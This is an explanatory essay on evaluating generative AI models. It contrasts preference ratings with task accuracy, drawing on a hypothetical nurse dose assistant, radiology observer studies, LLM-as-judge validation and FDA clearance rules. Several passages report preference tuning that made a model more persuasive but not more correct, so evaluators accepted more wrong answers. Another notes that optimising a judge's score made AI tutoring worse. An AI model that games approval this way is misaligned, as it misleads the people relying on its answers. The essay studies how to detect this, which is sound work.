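Both before and after tuning, 60 of every 100 answers are correct and 40 are wrong. Before tuning, the nurses accept 48 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones, or 60 in all. After tuning, they accept 54 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, or 76 in all. Of the 16 additional answers they accept, 10 are wrong. If the company measured only approval, it would report a 16-point improvement even though the assistant is right only as often as before.

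The nurses are in effect observers whose task is to tell correct answers from wrong ones, so the company can calculate their d′:

before: Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.30) = 0.842 + 0.524 ≈ 1.37

after: Φ⁻¹(0.90) − Φ⁻¹(0.55) = 1.282 − 0.126 ≈ 1.16

Their threshold for accepting an answer is

−½ [Φ⁻¹(correct accepted) + Φ⁻¹(wrong accepted)]

which is 0 when they are as likely to reject a correct answer as to accept a wrong one, and negative when they lean towards accepting. It moves from −0.16 to −0.70. The nurses have become worse at telling right from wrong, and they also accept answers more readily.

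A looser threshold normally suggests that the nurses have become less strict, but the same numbers would arise if they kept their standard and the answers became more convincing, by 0.44 standard deviations for correct answers and 0.65 for wrong ones. The company can make a change in strictness less likely by mixing the two versions' answers in random order without labels, so that the nurses can't knowingly apply a different standard to each version.

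Whether the tuned version is worse to use depends on how much harm a mistake does. The nurses now act on 6 more correct answers and 10 more wrong ones per 100. This is a net benefit only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one. That could be true for film recommendations, but it is very unlikely to be true for drug doses.

The rise in approval is misleading, and it is also the easiest result to detect. If all judgements were independent, the company would need about 130 per version for an 80% chance of detecting it, but about 2,900 to detect the fall in d′. About 145 would be enough to detect that nurses accept more of the wrong answers, so a small study should report how often this happens, even if it can't estimate d′ precisely.

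Wen and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind. They didn't tell evaluators which version of the model had written an answer, and no evaluator saw the same question twice. After the model was trained, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31% to 46% for programs. For questions about long passages, it rose from 43% to 59% with one reward model and from 41% to 48% with the other.

Chandna and colleagues found bugs that affect what these figures mean. The reward models never received the passages the questions were about, and in some 86% to 88% of examples the model itself received too little of the passage to work out the answer. With these bugs fixed and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would also have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers. A before-and-after comparison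 measures the effect of one training run on one model, and the result may not hold for other runs.

### Deciding what to claim

The company should write down its claim before it collects data. "Nurses prefer the tuned version" and "nurges get more doses right with the tuned version" need different evidence. If the company chooses between them afterwards, it can pick whichever result looks better.

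The claim should name the task, the user and the source of truth. Investigators can test a model alone, ask people to review its answers, or have people do a job with it, and these methods can give very different results. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants were asked to name possible underlying conditions and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

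When the models received the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group did better than they did. This was partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People also overlooked good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as people included one in their final answer. These models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a developer would have to test that with people.

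The study also shows how to build a reference standard when there is no biopsy. Three doctors revised each description until they agreed on the right course of action. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they considered relevant. For the dose assistant, the prescribing information provides most of the reference standard. The company should still decide in advance how to mark an answer that gives the right dose but omits a dangerous interaction with another drug.

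### Testing both versions on the same items

Testing the model on the same questions before and after tuning isolates the effect of tuning. A comparison with a different model would also reflect differences in size, design and training data.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, show that mixing human and AI agents in one comparison can make better conversations look less likely to end in a sale. They studied a Chinese matchmaking company whose agents sell subscriptions to parents seeking partners for their adult children. A language model scored each conversation on seven qualities, such as empathy and memory for what the parent had said. In a pilot with 14 conversations, the human ones came from completed sales and the AI ones from chats with high engagement, none of which led to a sale. The conversations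 that ended without a sale had the higher average score (2.70 against 2.48). In a second sample of 60 conversations, all with human agents, those that ended in a sale scored higher (2.82 against 2.46).

Testing both versions on the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. If each version answered a different set of 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would be about ±6 percentage points. If both answered the same 500 questions, and exactly one version was right on 10% of them, the interval would be about ±3 points.

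Preference and performance need to be measured separately on those items. One group of nurses can say which of two answers they prefer, while another group uses the answers to work out doses. If the same nurses have to do both, they should do the task first, as the readers in the leg-vein study did, so that comparing the answers doesn't help them work out the doses.

Participants shouldn't know which version they are using. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) states in its subtitle that user evaluations of language models reflect expectations more than performance. A nurse who knows one version is new may expect it to be better.

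### Choosing the questions and the people

The test needs more rare and difficult cases than a random sample would provide. Suppose 2% of nurses' questions concern doses for newborns, and tuning lowers accuracy on these from 90% to 60%. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, and a random sample of 500 questions would include only about ten on newborns. The company could instead include 200 such questions, report accuracy on them separately, and weight them at 2% in the overall figure.

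The matchmaking researchers had the same problem. Only about 0.5% of conversations led to a sale, so a random sample of 60 would probably have contained none. They instead chose 25 conversations with a sale and 35 without, which let them compare the two groups but means that the sample's sales rate doesn't estimate the real one.

The test should also include questions for which the quality that tuning encourages is unhelpful. If nurses prefer confident answers, some questions should leave out the patient's weight when no safe answer is possible without it. Otherwise the company would make the same kind of mistake Visser and colleagues warned about, which was showing radiologists only malignant lesions when asking how much contrast they like.

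Investigators need to sample people as well as questions, for the same reasons that radiologists use several readers and many cases. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people solved maths problems or wrote documents with one of nine assistants. By chance, 34 pairs of people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in about a third of these pairs only one person got the right answer. A study with one user per question could easily mistake such differences for differences between assistants. If a study has only a few questions, its result may depend on which topics came up.

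### Reporting both results and testing again

The company should publish both the preference and accuracy results, even if they conflict, because each can change what it should do next. If nurses prefer the tuned version and the confidence interval rules out any important loss of accuracy, the company can reasonably release it and describe it as more pleasant to use. If accuracy rises but nurses dislike the new answers, they may stop using the assistant, so its developers should look at the answers' length and tone before giving up the gain in accuracy.

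Combining everything into one score would hide such conflicts. In the matchmaking study, the average over all seven qualities had a correlation of 0.27 with sales. The correlation was 0.37 for finding out what the parent needed and only 0.02 for memory. The researchers did not test whether 0.37 is significantly higher than 0.27. Even so, a company that tuned its agents to raise the average could spend much of its effort on memory without selling any more subscriptions.

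A generator should be tested again after any further training, because gentle preference tuning can raise accuracy while stronger tuning lowers it. Each test should include some new questions, in case developers have trained the model on the old ones or made choices based on its scores on them.

### When can an automated judge replace people?

Developers often ask another language model to judge outputs instead of recruiting people. Radiology's equivalent is the model observer. Either should replace people only after investigators have shown that it ranks systems in the same order as human task performance does.

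That check should include systems from before and after tuning. Zarei and colleagues' conventional index and radiologists' accuracy both rose with lesion size, but they moved in opposite directions when the hospital switched to low-dose deep-learning reconstruction. Similarly, a language-model judge could be good at separating strong models from weak ones and still give a higher score to a tuned model that has only become more persuasive.

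Most validation studies do not check this. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), researchers typically validate judges by how well they agree with human ratings, rankings or preferences. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did so with five recent judges and 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering nine systems. Each judge saw every comparison twice, with the order of the replies swapped. For 23 pairs of systems, human voters had a clear favourite:

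| Judge | Rank correlation with human votes | Pairs with a clear verdict | Verdicts that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

Han and Kim preregistered a prediction that the median correlation would be above 0.8. It was 0.67, so they reported that the evidence did not support their prediction. Preregistration meant they couldn't lower the threshold afterwards to claim success.

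A developer without human votes might use a second judge to confirm the first judge's verdicts. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one where both disagreed with the voters. Keeping Luna's verdicts only when either of the other two agreed removed most of Luna's errors, but left verdicts on only 8 of the 23 pairs. Without the votes, a developer could not have known which judge was unreliable.

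The votes are preference ratings, so matching them closely doesn't show that a judge is accurate. Haiku agreed with voters more often than the larger Claude models did, but Han and Kim point out that this doesn't make its verdicts more correct. In the dose example, a judge that copied the nurses' decisions perfectly would approve of the tuned version as much as the nurses do.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose testing whether a judge keeps its verdict when an edit preserves the quality being assessed and changes it when a small edit alters that quality. A judge of the dose assistant's answers should ignore rewording but change its verdict when 5 mg becomes 50 mg. The researchers also found that a simple method that looks only at an answer's surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. A judge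 can therefore agree with voters fairly often without checking whether either answer is true.

Some studies do compare judges with outcomes. *Toward Sustainable AI Deployment* (2026) used 182 business tasks with checkable answers, and the judge ranked the models in line with their accuracy. Claude Sonnet's average score from the judge was 0.781, and its accuracy was 0.786. The judge agreed with the answer key on 84% to 94% of tasks, depending on the model. This is good evidence for using a judge on such tasks, but developers can usually mark them without one.

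Developers most need judges for work that has no answer key, such as essays and legal opinions. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning about German law, a judge's pass or fail decisions matched human graders' more closely on solutions written by people (a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on solutions written by language models (0.40). The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 30 human solutions and 15 from models, but it is still a reason to validate a judge on the kind of output it will assess.

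Developers can also simulate users. Dou and colleagues had language models play students and writers, using profiles of how real people had written and behaved. Another model rated the assistants. The rank correlation between its ratings and those of real users was 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 without the profiles. The profiles also made the simulated students significantly better at reproducing whether the real students had reached the right answer.

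Dou and colleagues then used this method to test 18 assistants on 50 maths problems. Their published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.74 between the judge's ratings of an assistant's conversations and the number of problems the simulated students solved with it. Ratings and task performance therefore broadly agreed, but the assistants varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank than two versions of the same assistant.

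In the medical study, simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people would perform. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did well in different scenarios. Standard exam questions were no better a guide, since models sometimes scored above 80% on a topic while their users scored below 20%. Bean, Payne and colleagues told the simulator only to act as a patient without medical knowledge, whereas Dou and colleagues built their profiles from real conversations. That may explain part of the difference between their results, but it also means that developers need data from real users before they can simulate them well.

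None of these studies tests whether a judge ranks the versions of a model from before and after preference tuning in the same order as people's task performance does. A developer that wants to rely on a judge for this would have to run that test itself, with enough systems to make the result informative. A judge guessing at random would rank four systems in the correct order 1 time in 24. Even with nine systems, Han and Kim could not tell from the rankings alone whether a judge's disagreements with voters were systematic or random.

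A judge also stops being an independent check once developers train a model to raise its scores. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports a case in which optimising a measure of teaching quality made AI tutoring worse. Developers should therefore keep the judge they use for assessment out of training, and check it against human judgements again after each major change.

### What FDA clearance covers

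One broad evaluation of a generator is not enough evidence for every use. The way imaging software reaches the US market shows the problem. The FDA puts most radiological imaging devices in the middle of its three risk classes, and their manufacturers usually only have to show substantial equivalence to an existing device, which is called the 510(k) route.

Delfino and colleagues explain that FDA guidance for MRI, nuclear medicine, ultrasound and digital X-ray calls for laboratory tests, overall assessments of image quality, and sample clinical images that show the system can produce pictures of diagnostic quality. Sample images can reveal gross faults, but not how often radiologists would miss a small tumour.

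GE, for example, collected preference ratings for its deep-learning reconstruction, which the FDA first cleared in 2019. According to the evidence summary reproduced by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, GE reconstructed the raw data from 60 past scans with both its iterative method and the new network. Three radiologists from a group of nine viewed the two versions of each case side by side and rated image quality for diagnostic use on a five-point scale.

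Both methods used the same raw data, and preference is a reasonable guide in such comparisons. But a hospital would be wrong to take clearance as evidence that it can also lower the dose. In Corey Jensen's study, GE's reduced-dose images scored higher on a five-point scale even though radiologists missed more of the smallest lesions on them.

Manufacturers can add task-based measures to ratings. Innolitics' *SubtleHD-CT (1.x)* describes denoising software that was tested with phantoms in scanners from three companies. The manufacturer reported a higher detectability index (d′) than with filtered back projection. Radiologists also rated 270 past cases and found them good enough for diagnosis. The d′ result measures task performance more directly than the ratings do, though conventional versions of d′ can overstate the benefit of neural networks for patients.

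The FDA has reasons for not demanding more evidence. The law requires it to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will answer its questions, and Delfino and colleagues say that clinical studies of every possible task would not meet that standard. The agency also tries to ask makers of similar products for the same kinds of evidence. It can't foresee every use, and manufacturers must monitor and report problems after a device goes on sale. Delfino and colleagues would like researchers to develop and validate computed metrics that could substitute for clinical tests of specific tasks.

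If a manufacturer submits data showing that its device is safe and effective for a particular task, the device's official indications can include that claim and information about its performance. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry on General/Specific Intended Use* explains how the agency decides whether a specific use already falls within a general one. *General vs. Specific Claims Guidance Lists Seven Criteria For FDA Decisions*, a trade newsletter's report on the 1998 draft, says that one consideration is how well the measures used to evaluate the general use apply to the specific one. If the FDA decides that the use is new, the manufacturer may need premarket approval, a more demanding process.

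AI developers could make the same distinction. A high place in a ranking based on votes supports a general claim that people like an assistant's replies. To claim that the assistant helps nurses find the right dose, the developer would need a study of nurses using it to find doses.

Developers should also decide in advance which updates to a generative model will require another task-based test, because they change these models much more often than manufacturers change imaging software. When the FDA clears a device, it can approve a plan for future changes so that the manufacturer doesn't need a new clearance for each one, though its record of a 2021 clearance for GE's reconstruction software lists no such plan.

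### What a good task result leaves unproved

Even a well-designed observer study covers only part of the way from an image to a benefit for the patient. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, divided that path into six levels. The table adds what each might mean for the dose assistant:

| Level | Diagnostic imaging | Dose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The image is sharp and has little noise | The reply is clear and complete |
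| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Readers find the disease | Nurses arrive at the right dose |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | The scan changes what the doctor believes is wrong | The reply changes what the nurse thinks the dose should be |
| 4. Treatment | The doctor changes the treatment plan | The patient receives a different dose |
| 5. Patient outcome | The patient lives longer or feels better | Fewer patients come to harm |
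| 6. Society | The benefits justify the cost | The benefits justify the cost |

Success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. Readers may find a seventh metastasis in a liver that already has six, which improves accuracy at level 2 but changes nothing at level 4 if the patient was going to have chemotherapy anyway. Similarly, the assistant might help nurses in a test but make no difference on a ward where a pharmacist already corrects every dose.

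Preference ratings mostly concern level 1, and the observer studies in radiology measure level 2. Evidence about generative models is scarcer at higher levels. In their review of research on AI tutors, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found many evaluations of teaching quality, but much less evidence that students learned more, and less still that they later remembered what they had learned or could apply it to new problems. The human studies they reviewed show that AI tutors can improve learning, but the benefit depends on how the tutor structures its teaching, how engaged the student is, and how the researchers measure learning.

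Higher levels also raise the question of who benefits. The matchmaking study measured completed sales, which are firmer evidence than a quality score, but a sale is an outcome for the company. The parents paid up to 1,688 yuan a year, and the study did not test whether their children found partners.

### The objection of cost

Human studies are slow and expensive, and a developer that releases new versions every few weeks can't run one for every task with each release. In Dou and colleagues' project, a conversation with a person cost $5.33 for maths and $6.50 for documents, while a simulated one cost about 10 cents. Specialists cost more, and Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for each judgement of a program in a project that took 150 hours of human evaluation.

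These studies cost little compared with developing a leading model. Dou and colleagues paid about $10,000 for more than 900 conversations with nine assistants. Bean, Payne and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the cost of the doctors or the researchers' time. For the dose assistant, 145 judgements of each version at three minutes each would take under 15 hours of nurses' time. A real study would need more judgements, because those from the same nurse are not independent, but even four times as many would take only about 60 hours.

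Developers can also save human studies for the cases where they matter most. They can run automatic tests with known answers on every version and use a validated judge to screen out obviously worse ones. Human studies should test the versions a developer plans to release, on tasks where mistakes are both serious and hard for users to see, such as calculating drug doses rather than writing birthday cards. A developer that can't afford a human study for a task can still publish its preference results, provided it claims only that people like the new version better.
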